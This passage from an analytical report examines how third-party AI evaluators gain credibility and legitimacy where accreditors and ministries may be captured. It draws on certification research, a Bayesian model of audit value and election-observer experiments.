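# Who counts as a legitimate third-party AI evaluator where local institutions are captured

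## Third-party AI evaluation and what capture does to it

A third-party AI evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI system, or checks what others claim about it, and is separate from both the system's developer and its user. Governments, insurers and customers want such evaluators because the developer knows far more about the system than anyone else does and gains when others think well of it. Shareholders want outside accountants for much the same reason. Many proposals for AI evaluation assume that a country has honest public bodies that will decide who is fit to evaluate, read the reports and act on them. In some countries those bodies serve the government of the day or a company, and people there know it. An evaluator there depends on institutions that may want a particular answer.

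### Who assesses, and what they issue

The vocabulary of third-party evaluation comes from product safety and trade. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the common glossary of two international standards organisations, classifies assessments by the assessor's interest. In first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the product, such as a buyer, consumer group or government purchasing office. In third-party assessment, the assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the product.

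Whether an evaluation is first-, second- or third-party depends more on who controls the evaluator than on what the evaluator is called. A consultant who acts for the developer and under its control does first-party work, and an outside firm that a purchaser controls does second-party work. If a ministry is the deployer of an AI system (the organisation that puts it to use) and also controls the laboratory that tests it, the test is a second-party assessment, whatever the ministry calls it. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from someone else's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), so an evaluator that nobody else controls can still be biased.

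"Evaluation" is the broadest of the terms used here. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, so a set of test questions counts. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which gives outsiders assurance that an organisation's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates, and its *conformity assessment* page refers readers to outside certifiers. Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial. An accreditor grants, checks and withdraws it.

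People who work on AI use terms such as "audit" freely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions for an audit from aerospace: external auditors, a traceable process under a standard, and evidence gathered at the level where a fault could occur, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. The paper then reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds of them proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

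### The chain behind a report

Any evaluation report is part of a chain that runs from a standard to an accreditor, an evaluator, the evaluated system, and finally an authority that acts on the report.

A scheme owner is the organisation that writes a certification standard and sets the rules for those who certify against it. The standard has to be one that a bad system can fail. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim, and the public would learn almost nothing. The standard also has to cover the harm at issue. A test of whether a model helps people build weapons doesn't measure whether it reads a disability claim correctly.

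An accreditor must be able to refuse applicants and to remove evaluators that can no longer be trusted. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines the licensed evaluators that several American states now favour, and argues that such a body cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or status. A higher body must do so, but it need not be the state. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority can also come from contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners. This possibility is important to the section "Accrediting evaluators when the national accreditor is distrusted".

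In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and findings, and publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. They also require that evaluators have the means to run and repeat the tests, and that their institutions last long enough to keep assessing. An evaluator who is free to publish anything but cannot run the model has to rely on outputs that someone else produced.

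Evaluators have to test the system that people actually face. Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding to a particular version, setting and group of users, and would have evaluators repeat the assessment when any of these changes. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. A deployer could also submit one configuration for testing and run a different one.

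Finally, some authority must have the power and the will to act on an unfavorable report, for instance by suspending the system or reopening past decisions. Whether it can act depends largely on how serious a finding the law requires. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, floated to the US Congress. Under it the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A welfare system that wrongly turned away thousands of claimants could fall well below that threshold.

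Legislators have already built national bodies into chains of this kind. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how the European Union's Digital Services Act gives special standing to "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices of illegal content the platforms must handle first. Each member state designates a regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, to award that standing, so the arrangement can be no more trustworthy than that regulator.

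In late 2026 most outside evaluators of the most capable AI systems work at the invitation of the companies that build them. Kalkar and colleagues report that the company either opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and that it controls the terms in both cases. In September Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories. The same month six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Governments also test models through public AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes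 have examined some models before release, and an international network of ten institutes has published three joint exercises. Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for the latest exercise, though Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models. Outside evaluation is rarely compulsory. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, while California's new law lets evaluators seek state recognition but doesn't require anyone to use them.

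### Capture and incapacity

Capture occurs when a public or oversight body comes to consistently serve the interests of those it should oversee, or of those in power. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation and as a rule get it designed and run for their own benefit. They succeed because a few firms with much at stake organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. One of the benefits they seek is control over who may enter the trade. Accreditation provides that control, so established audit firms have a motive to push an accreditor to disadvantage newcomers, regardless of what AI developers want.

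In a 2000 World Bank paper on formerly communist countries, Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann used the term "state capture" for firms shaping laws and decrees through illicit private payments to officials. A firm that pays for a decree legalising a breach has captured part of the state, whereas paying an inspector to overlook the breach is ordinary administrative corruption. In the chain of assurance, the equivalent of state capture would be a standard written so that the favoured system cannot fail it. Everyone later in the chain could then work honestly and still reach the wrong result.

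Both accounts describe capture by private firms. A government can also capture an evaluation body by choosing who heads it, what it may spend and which reports it may publish. Influence doesn't require payment, either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a study which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of the leading AI companies, who move in the same circles and share a view of which risks matter. Whether that amounts to capture is debatable, but it does make some questions less likely to come up.

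Evaluators can also miss things without being corrupted, because they lack money, staff or expertise. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias that draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, describes certifiers in developing countries without the money or staff to take on AI work. The main international standard for managing AI is new, and few people understand it well. Testing is also expensive. One broad evaluation of 30 language models cost about $38,000 in access fees and took an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time. India initially set aside roughly $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil roughly $7 million, compared with $65 million in 2025 for the British institute alone.

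Incapacity and capture can look identical from outside, since both let faulty systems through. But an evaluator who lacks skill or equipment will miss faults in the government's system and in its critics' systems alike, whereas a captured one makes errors that favour somebody. Money and training help with incapacity, but a captured body will use them to produce better-looking reports.

It is often hard to tell whether a real case involves capture or mere incapacity. Kalkar and colleagues describe one in Michigan, where the state's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's Auditor General asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it in credible, complete and timely form, and later audits suffered. Nothing in the account shows bad intent, and dependence on a supplier could explain all of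 it, but an agency with something to hide might have left much the same record. A government can also create incapacity on purpose, by denying resources to an inspectorate whose scrutiny it wants to avoid. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about who gains from the errors, which is covered in "Finding out which institutions are captured, and by whom".

### Legitimacy and credibility

Legitimacy is a given audience's acceptance that an evaluator has the right to judge. It can vary by audience, since a ministry may accept an evaluator whom the people subject to the ministry's decisions reject ("Deciding whose acceptance the evaluator needs" covers the theories). Credibility is how much an evaluator's findings deserve to be believed, which can differ from how much anyone believes them.

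An evaluator can have legitimacy with very little evidence that it is credible. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes licensed AI evaluators, in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Yet the standards and accreditors needed to judge such evaluators barely existed. Law can widen this gap, because it can make an evaluator legitimate without making its tests any better. Terzis and colleagues observe that the new European and British statutes settle disputes over who should audit by recognising certain actors as the legitimate ones.

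The reverse is also possible. A foreign university laboratory with full access, sound methods and no stake in the result might show that a benefits system rejects valid claims. The ministry could call the finding interference, local newspapers could repeat that, and the claimants might have no reason to trust a laboratory they had never heard of. The laboratory would have high credibility but almost no legitimacy, and the system would probably keep running.

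### What a pass is worth in an imagined country

In a hypothetical country, the social affairs ministry buys an AI system that decides welfare claims. The same ministry appoints the head of the national accreditor. The accreditor licenses a private laboratory, which tests the system, passes it, and sends its report to the ministry.

The laboratory is formally a third party because it neither uses the system nor takes orders from the developer. But the ministry that uses the system chooses the person who can end the laboratory's licence, and the same ministry would have to act on a bad report. Even without a bribe, remembering what happened to the last evaluator who failed one of the ministry's purchases can be enough to sway the laboratory's director.

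How much should a claimant learn from the pass? Let $s$ be the chance, before any test, that the system is sound. Let $b$ be the chance that an honest evaluator misses a fault, and $c$ the chance that the evaluator is captured and passes everything. Assume that sound systems always pass. A faulty system can then pass in two ways: the evaluator is captured (probability $c$), or it is honest and misses the fault (probability $(1-c)b$). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

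$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,(c + (1-c)\,b)}$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, 600 of every 1,000 systems are sound and 400 are faulty. An honest evaluator passes all 600 sound systems and 40 faulty ones, so a system that passes has a 94% chance of being sound. If the probability of capture is $c = 0.5$, 220 faulty systems pass on average, and that chance falls to 73%. At $c = 0.9$ it is 62%, barely above the 60% that the claimant could have assumed without a test.

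| Chance of capture ($c$) | Faulty systems that pass, of 400 | Chance that a passed system is sound | Same, if honest evaluators never missed a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 93.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 220 | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.9 | 364 | 62.2% | 62.5% |

The last column illustrates the difference between capture and incapacity. When the chance of capture is 50%, training that stopped honest evaluators from ever missing anything would raise the value of a pass by less than two percentage points. With these numbers, even a chance of capture of about 7% is enough to lower the value of a pass below 90%.

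Repeating a test helps when an evaluator is poorly equipped, but hardly at all when the evaluator may be captured. An honest but poorly equipped evaluator who misses 55% of faults gives a pass the same 73% value as the evaluator who may be captured. If each tests the system twice, and honest misses are independent from one test to the next, two passes from the poorly equipped evaluator raise the figure to 83%. Two passes from the evaluator who may be captured raise it only to 75%, because a captured evaluator who passed the system once will pass it again.

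A failing report, by contrast, is conclusive in this model however suspect its author, because only an honest evaluator ever fails a system and only a faulty system ever fails. Fails also become rare. At $c = 0.9$, an average of 36 of the 400 faulty systems would receive one, compared with 360 under an honest evaluator. The assumption that a captured evaluator never fails a system is generous. An evaluator who serves the ministry might well fail a sound system from a supplier the ministry dislikes, and a fail would then also be weaker evidence.

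The model also understates the damage from capture because it holds $s$, the share of sound systems, fixed. A developer who expects to pass regardless has less reason to build carefully. If that expectation lowered $s$ from 60% to 40%, a system that passed would have a 55% chance of being sound, given even odds that the evaluator is captured.

The public never observes $c$, so each reader of the report has to guess it, and the guesses will run high in a country where the ministry picks the accreditor. Suppose the laboratory is entirely honest but claimants put the chance of capture at 0.9. They will then have 62% confidence in a pass from the laboratory, when 94% would be justified.

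## Finding out which institutions are captured, and by whom

In that example the claimants had to guess how likely it was that the ministry controlled the laboratory. An investigator can make a better guess by asking who has power over each body in the chain and what those people want it to find.

### Power over each link

For each institution, an investigator can record who appoints its head, who can dismiss the head early, who funds it, who can withhold its reports, and who would be hurt by an unfavorable report. The danger arises when someone who holds one of the first four powers would also be hurt by an unfavorable report. Holding one of these powers isn't capture in itself, since every laboratory gets its money from somebody.

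The law gives some of the answers, but practice can differ. A statute may promise the head of an accreditor a six-year term when every recent head has resigned within months of a change of government. Past events are better evidence: what happened to the last official who signed an unfavorable report and to the budget the year after, how long finished reports waited for publication, and whether the accreditor has ever refused anyone. Formal status proves little, since the Moscow anti-doping laboratory held international accreditation while its staff hid athletes' positive tests ("Accrediting evaluators when the national accreditor is distrusted").

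All this establishes motive and opportunity, but to find out whether anyone has used them, the investigator has to look at the laboratory's errors. Suppose she gives it 20 systems, each with one planted fault of similar difficulty, and labels ten as coming from the ministry's favourite supplier and ten as coming from its rivals. The laboratory misses eight of the favourite's faults and two of the rivals'. An incompetent but unbiased laboratory would tend to miss about five of each, and its ten misses would benefit the favourite at least this strongly only about 1% of the time. Where nobody can plant faults, old reports may still show signs of bias. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors' pollution readings bunched just below the legal limit ("Appointing, paying and re-checking evaluators").

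### Four kinds of captor

The remedy depends on who has captured the institution. More public money would help a laboratory that depends on developers' fees, but it would give a hostile government another means of control.

| Captor | Usual source of power | Errors to expect | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Appointments, budgets, licences, secrecy rules | Leniency towards the state's own systems and its allies' | Appointments and publication that ministers cannot block |
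| AI developer | Fees, model access, technical knowledge, future jobs | Leniency towards that developer | Payment through a common fund, legal rights of access |
| Foreign state or donor | Grants, equipment, training, diplomatic pressure | Silence about the donor's companies, neglect of local harms | Several funders, local choice of what to test |
| Auditing trade | Seats on standards committees, control over who may qualify | Leniency towards paying clients, standards that reward paperwork | Open entry, penalties for certifiers who pass bad systems |

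Foreign influence often shows in what nobody tests. Dias gives the example of a well-known test of bias in language models that covers nine traits, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. A laboratory that ran it honestly on a foreign grant would miss a common form of discrimination in India. The omission comes from using a test designed elsewhere, which isn't capture, but it would become capture if the funder discouraged the laboratory from adding caste. Foreign governments also apply pressure openly, mostly over access (see "Getting access, protecting evaluators, publishing results and withdrawing").

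Capture by the auditing trade is hard to spot because no single client or official directs it. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, describes an inquiry by the magazine *Tempo* into the timber certification that Indonesia set up to satisfy European import rules. Over a decade, auditors missed or overlooked violations in more than 100 cases, from land-grabbing to false reports about the type of wood. Some companies that lost a certificate hired another auditor and were certified again without fixing the problem.

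A scheme owner could stop this by removing bad certifiers. When criticized over corruption in Ukraine, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which owns a leading standard for sustainable forestry, said it investigates companies accused of illegal acts and suspends or ends their certificates when it finds proof. Earthsight, an environmental group, replied that the FSC fails to act against the certifiers who issued those certificates.

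Rich countries face similar allegations about AI. Terzis and colleagues studied the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, under which outsiders may audit the algorithms of large online platforms. They examined the services audit firms advertise and the firms' submissions to public consultations, and concluded that traditional audit firms may weaken both laws. They think standardised methods could suppress more ambitious research, and subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken it.

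The European legislators' answer is in the Digital Services Act. A platform pays for its own audit, but the auditor must not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous year, sell it any in the following year, or take a fee that depends on the result. Defenders of the big firms can add that few others have the staff to examine a platform with hundreds of millions of users. These are good answers to the worry that a platform will influence its own auditor, but they don't address the complaint about what the whole trade comes to accept as an audit. That complaint dates from 2024, before the first audits under the Act came out, so it predicts capture rather than showing that it has happened.

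### Can private certification escape a corrupt state?

Private certifiers are a possible alternative where a country's public bodies are captured. Researchers have studied this mostly through ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Certification is voluntary, requires an outside audit and costs a plant roughly $25,000 to $100,000. In theory, corruption could either raise or lower the value of a certificate. A clean legal record proves nothing where environmental inspectors take bribes, so buyers have more reason to rely on a private certificate. But buyers who think that everybody takes bribes will suspect the private auditors too.

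*Corruption and Environmental Certification*, a 2009 working paper by Montiel, Husted and Christmann that became a 2012 article, found signs of both effects in Mexico. It examined 433 car-parts plants, 69 of which held certificates by 2004. It measured corruption using state averages from a 2001 survey of 3,985 businesses, which asked how honest the federal environment agency was and how often firms like the respondent's bribed inspectors at each level of government. With controls for size, foreign ownership, inspections and other factors, plants were more likely to hold a certificate in states where businesses thought the agency dishonest, and less likely where bribery in general was common. The coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in distrust of the agency went with almost 40% higher odds of certification, and a similar rise in general bribery with odds about a third lower.

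The finding about the agency is fragile. Without the controls, the correlation between the agency's corruption score and certification is 0.01. All plants in a state share the same two corruption scores, so the 433 plants provide only 19 distinct pairs. Veracruz, where the agency had its worst rating, had only one plant in the sample, and it was certified. Both effects were weaker among firms exporting to Japan, perhaps because distant customers knew little about differences between Mexican states. But the authors looked at Japan and Europe separately only after finding no such pattern among exporters as a whole.

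*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash 2013) compared the number of environmental certificates in 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. More corrupt countries had fewer certificates, other things equal, but they had more when foreign demand was higher. The paper measured export demand as the average number of certificates in the countries that bought a country's exports, weighted by each buyer's share of the trade, and measured demand from foreign investors the same way. In an otherwise average country with the corruption score of Nigeria or Paraguay in 2009, a rise in export demand from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it went with about 3.3 more certified plants, and the same rise in investor demand with about 1.7, compared with a median of 18 certificates in the data. In the least corrupt countries, neither kind of demand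 had a positive effect. Firms under a corrupt government apparently used the certificate to escape their country's reputation among foreign customers.

Good government can also help private certification, at least at the start. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011), in *Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, found that early adoption of ISO 14001 was more likely in countries with an active civil society and a government committed to environmental protection, but that these influences faded later.

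All three studies explain who gets certificates, but not who deserves them. Berliner and Prakash cite several studies in which certified plants polluted less or obeyed the law better, but they also mention anecdotal evidence that auditors rarely fail the firms that employ them. *Does Ecocertification in Developing Countries Boost Compliance?* (2012) points out that clean firms may also be the most likely to apply, and few studies in poorer countries account for this. ISO 14001 also depends partly on national institutions, because its auditors need approval from their country's standards body.

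*Rules without Rights* (Bartley 2018) examines what certification changed in forests and factories in Indonesia, which became a democracy after 1998, and China, which did not. Between 2007 and 2014, Bartley conducted 145 interviews with auditors, managers, union leaders, garment workers and others about the FSC's forestry standard and SA8000, a factory labour standard. If private rules could bypass the state, they should have worked in much the same way in both countries.

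Companies found it easier to get certified in China than in Indonesia. Indonesian unions and land-rights groups pressed auditors to apply the standards as written, which made certification slower and more expensive. The Chinese state suppressed such conflicts, so auditors might never see them. SA8000 requires companies to respect workers' freedom of association, but China has no independent unions, and auditors there either ignored the rule or redefined it. Bartley compared certified and uncertified Chinese factories using a survey by Peking University researchers, and found that they were not very different. This makes capture hard to detect, because a high pass rate and few complaints can mean either that the systems are good or that nobody dares to complain.

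Bartley concludes that private rules cannot overcome the politics of the place where auditors apply them. *Transnational Governance* (Quack, 2019), a review of Bartley's book, finds the evidence against bypassing the state convincing. However, Quack suspects that Bartley overgeneralises in claiming that domestic rules typically prevail when they conflict with private ones. Other studies have found governments adapting national rules to match private standards. Quack also doubts that binding law and penalties are always the best way to get compliance, since some companies and regulators need help to build the necessary skills.

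Much of the dispute over whether private certification replaces a bad state or inherits its faults comes from confusing demand for certificates with their reliability. A corrupt government can increase the demand for private certificates and also make them less reliable. The statistical studies are about demand. Bartley's evidence bears more directly on reliability, which is what a welfare claimant cares about, though it covers only two industries in two countries.

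### When the government is the deployer

Most of this research assumes that a company wants the certificate and that the state is, at worst, a bad regulator. But the state often deploys AI itself, as the ministry does in the imagined country.

The nearest parallel in Bartley's book is Perum Perhutani, Indonesia's state forestry company. The Rainforest Alliance, an American organisation, certified its teak plantations in 1990 and suspended the certificates about a decade later, after violent clashes between the company's armed guards and villagers. Perhutani disarmed its guards and began sharing production with villagers, and several of its forests regained their certificates, though villagers still had little control over the land. Furniture makers sold Perhutani's teak to European and American buyers who wanted certified wood. A welfare ministry has no such customers, and claimants cannot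 turn to a rival ministry. So the foreign demand that Berliner and Prakash measured is missing, unless a development bank or other lender requires an honest evaluation as a condition of its money.

An investigator should judge each body separately on public and private systems, because an accreditor that is strict with companies may still go easy on its own minister.

### Measuring capture and trust

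Published indices are a tempting shortcut. Berliner and Prakash used the World Bank's Control of Corruption score, which combines many surveys and expert ratings of how far people use public power for private gain, including capture of the state by elites. The method treats each source as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity. After rescaling, source $k$ gives country $i$ the score $y_{ik} = g_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$, where $g_i$ is the country's true level and the error $\varepsilon_{ik}$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$. If true levels have mean 0 and variance 1 across countries, the estimate is

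$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_k y_{ik}/\sigma_k^2}{1 + \sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

so noisier sources count for less. The formula assumes that the sources err independently. If several rating firms rely on the same foreign business people, they will share the same mistakes, and the method will treat their agreement as accuracy.

A national score also hides differences between institutions. In the Mexican survey, businesses in the state of Coahuila reported less bribery than average but rated the environment agency as less honest than average. The survey that Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used to study state capture was more specific about institutions. It asked managers how much their firms suffered when others bought parliamentary votes, decrees or court decisions, so nobody had to admit to buying one. But questions about purchases won't reveal a government that controls an accreditor by appointing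 its head.

Surveys of trust ask people how much confidence they have in a named institution. They measure legitimacy, and can be a very poor guide to credibility. Montiel and colleagues cite research in Mexico that linked corruption to lower trust in institutions generally, so people may distrust an honest laboratory because the police are corrupt. A captured body can be popular if the press covers it favourably. Many respondents won't know what an accreditor does, and some will be afraid to criticise it.

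A list experiment can reduce respondents' fear of answering honestly. A random half of them see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "the national accreditor is honest". No one has to reveal their answer about the accreditor. If the two groups agree with 2.0 and 2.3 statements on average, about 30% of people believe the accreditor is honest. If 70% call it honest when an interviewer asks directly, many are probably hiding their opinion. The list experiment only measures opinion, so the investigator still has to compare the result with the accreditor's record.

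### Questions for the imagined country

An investigator looking into the social affairs ministry's welfare system could work through these questions:

1. Who wrote the standard, and what could be wrong with a system that meets it? She should check whether wrongly rejected claims count as a fault, and whether anyone removed them from an earlier draft.
2. Who appoints, funds and can dismiss the accreditor's head? The ministry appoints. If it also sets the budget, a fixed term will protect the head very little.
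3. Whom has the accreditor refused or removed? It would be a bad sign if the only laboratory to lose its licence had failed one of the ministry's purchases.
4. Who chooses and pays the laboratory, and what else do they buy from it? If the developer pays, there are two possible captors.
5. Who receives the report, and can they keep it secret? It goes to the ministry. Unless someone else has a right to a copy, a fail could disappear.
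6. Who loses if the report is bad? The ministry would have to reopen old decisions, and the developer might lose the contract.
7. Whose faults does the laboratory miss? Planted faults or a comparison of past reports would help to distinguish favouritism from lack of skill.
8. Who could act if the ministry did not? A court, a parliamentary committee or a lender might, provided that it doesn't depend on the ministry too.
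9. Whom do claimants trust, and does that body's record justify it?

The ministry's name recurs in the answers, so the government is the leading suspect and the accreditor is the first body to examine. The laboratory may be honest, and replacing it while the ministry still controlled the accreditor would put the next laboratory in the same position.

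## Deciding whose acceptance the evaluator needs

Even if the investigator finds an honest laboratory to test the ministry's welfare system, the laboratory's findings will change nothing unless somebody accepts them. The people who could use those findings want different things from an evaluator.

### What each audience can grant or withhold

| Audience | What it can grant or withhold | What may put it off |
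|---|---|---|
| People subject to the system | Records of their own cases, complaints, appeals | Ties to the ministry, findings they cannot follow |
| Local courts and officials | Permission to work, acceptance as expert evidence, orders to reopen decisions | Methods with no basis in local law, closeness to the opposition |
| Opposition and press | Publicity, questions in parliament | Secrecy agreements |
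| Developer | Access to the model, technical records | Freedom to publish faults |
| Foreign buyers and lenders | Purchases, loan conditions | An evaluator or standard they don't recognise |
| Other governments | Recognition of certificates, diplomatic protection | Conflict with their own companies or allies |

An evaluator that gains one audience's acceptance can lose another's. A developer may open its model only to a laboratory that promises secrecy, and journalists will distrust a laboratory that has made that promise. A development bank may want a foreign evaluator whose name its board knows, but the ministry can more easily call a foreign evaluator's findings interference. If the opposition leader quotes the report approvingly at a rally, officials who might have acted on it quietly have a reason not to.

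International election observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's 2017 presidential election, but the country's Supreme Court then annulled it because it had not been transparent or verifiable enough. Kenyans wrote on Twitter that John Kerry, who had led one of the American missions, needn't bother coming back (*Do international observers go easy on African elections?*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Angry tweets don't measure public opinion, but an evaluator who passes an AI system that a local court later condemns can expect a similar reaction.

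### Theories of acceptance

People can accept an organisation for different reasons. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from an audience's self-interest, and moral legitimacy comes from its judgement that the organisation does the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when people understand the organisation or take it so much for granted that they never question it.

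A developer that expects a pass to attract customers grants the laboratory pragmatic legitimacy, and may withdraw it after a fail. Claimants who believe the laboratory treats people like them fairly grant it moral legitimacy, which could survive a finding they dislike. Financial auditors have cognitive legitimacy, since few investors ask why a company has an auditor. AI evaluators are too new to have much of it. A national accreditor that has approved testers of kettles and lifts for forty years may have plenty, and could keep it long after being captured by the ministry.

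Private certifiers can't order anyone to obey them. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), Benjamin Cashore argued that their authority comes from the market, because producers follow the rules when buyers down the supply chain prefer certified goods. Environmental groups gave forest owners a reason to join the FSC's scheme by pressing large retailers to favour wood certified under its standard. Cashore used Suchman's categories of legitimacy to explain the conflicts that followed. Forest owners mostly cared whether certification would be profitable, while environmental groups cared whether the rules were right, so making the rules strict enough to satisfy the groups could drive owners away. Forest industries set up rival schemes with rules that suited them better. A welfare ministry has no such buyers, but the developer of its AI system may have them if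 it hopes to sell the same system abroad.

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues concluded that scientific advice is more likely to influence action if the people concerned consider it credible (technically sound), salient (relevant to their decision) and legitimate (the result of a fair process that respected differing values and interests). All three are perceptions, so people can find advice credible even when it is wrong. Improving one can also damage another. If the laboratory lets ministry officials choose which types of claim to test, the results will be more relevant to the ministry, but claimants will have more reason to think the process unfair.

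Practitioners have their own list, the Credibility Principles published by ISEAL, an association of organisations that own sustainability standards. A proposed AI label would use them ("Testing the current plans for international AI evaluation"). The 2021 edition has ten principles: sustainability impacts, collaboration, value creation, measurable progress, stakeholder engagement, transparency, impartiality, reliability, truthfulness and continual improvement. A scheme owner who follows them will consult the people affected and manage conflicts of interest. But the principles don't settle whose view should prevail when those people disagree, or what to do when the state controls the accreditor. Following them also doesn't guarantee that anybody will trust the scheme. McDermott (2011), in *Trust, legitimacy and power in forest certification*, argued that certification depends more on trust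 than on certainty, and found little research on how trust develops between local people and distant ones.

### Which observers reassured Tunisians

The closest experimental evidence comes from election observation, where researchers have randomly varied what people hear about outside observers. Much of it comes from Tunisia, which held its first democratic parliamentary and presidential elections in late 2014, after its 2011 revolution.

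Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, surveyed 1,107 Tunisian adults face to face in the two weeks after the presidential runoff. Interviewers rolled dice to decide what to tell each person. One group heard that observers from the Arab League had monitored the voting and counting, and four other groups heard the same about observers from the European Union, the African Union, the United States or Tunisia. A control group heard nothing about observers. Everyone then said whether they trusted the results and whether the results reflected the will of the people. All five sets of observers had been present and had endorsed the election, but the interviewers did not mention the endorsements.

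On average, hearing about observers made no difference. The table converts the study's regression coefficients into percentage changes in odds.

| Observers | Odds of finding the election more credible, compared with no information | Odds of calling the observers capable, compared with Americans | Odds of calling them biased, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | +65% | +110% | −41% |
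| European Union | −2% | +62% | −19% |
| Tunisian | −4% | −9% | −20% |
| American | −16% | – | – |
| African Union | −27% | −18% | −50% |

Only the Arab League's observers made the election more credible. A 65% rise in odds would raise a person's chance of giving two favourable answers from 75% to about 83%. This result is uncertain, because a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the information had no effect. There is stronger evidence that the Arab League's observers had a different effect from the African Union's (p = 0.004).

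The Arab League's success is surprising, because experts rate its observers poorly. It sends small teams for a few days and has no standard method. Only 19% of Tunisians expressed confidence in it in a 2013 survey, and more of Bush and Prather's respondents felt favourable towards the European Union (80%) than towards Arab states (63%). Bush and Prather suggest that a shared language and history made the observers seem knowledgeable, and that a common bias seemed unlikely because the League's members had backed different sides in the region's politics. The African Union's observers seemed neutral but not very capable, and they didn't increase the election's credibility.

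In the statistical analysis, these perceptions account for about two-fifths of the Arab League's advantage over the other observers, but they may not be its cause because they were not randomly assigned. The effect was concentrated among people who had not supported the winning candidate. The winner's supporters already trusted the result, so observers could hardly raise their confidence.

Bush and Prather (2022), in *Intervener Identity*, found similar patterns in the United States and Georgia. In the United States, monitors made an election more credible only if people considered them capable and unbiased. In Georgia, where most people had already made up their minds about the election, such monitors made it more credible only to those with real doubts.

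Verdicts had modest effects as well. Bush and Prather (2017), in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, surveyed about 1,000 Tunisians in the week after the parliamentary election. Some heard about strengths that American or Tunisian observers had found, others heard about weaknesses, and a control group heard neither. People who heard about strengths rated the election's credibility 0.1 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who heard about weaknesses (p = 0.08). Voters for the winning party rated it about 0.5 points higher than everyone else, so party loyalty mattered far more than the observers' findings. Negative reports clearly changed the views only of supporters of Ennahda, the main losing party, and positive reports did not reassure them.

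A report on the welfare system might divide people in the same way. Claimants whose applications were rejected would be quick to believe that the system is faulty, and a report that passed it might do little to convince them otherwise.

### Friendly observers

If people judge observers partly by who sent them, a government has a reason to invite observers it can rely on. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) studies "zombie" monitors, international observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such a mission may consist of a few people who arrive on election day, visit few polling stations or none, and praise the vote before the polls have closed. Using data on 141 monitoring organisations, the paper found zombies at about 23% of national elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable, and by the end of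 the period about as many elections had zombies as had high-quality monitors.

Ten organisations observed Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has a long record of serious observation, wrote a critical 42-page report. It had already said that restrictive laws and the political environment prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the election competitive, open and free in a ten-page report. GUAM, another regional organisation, said the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

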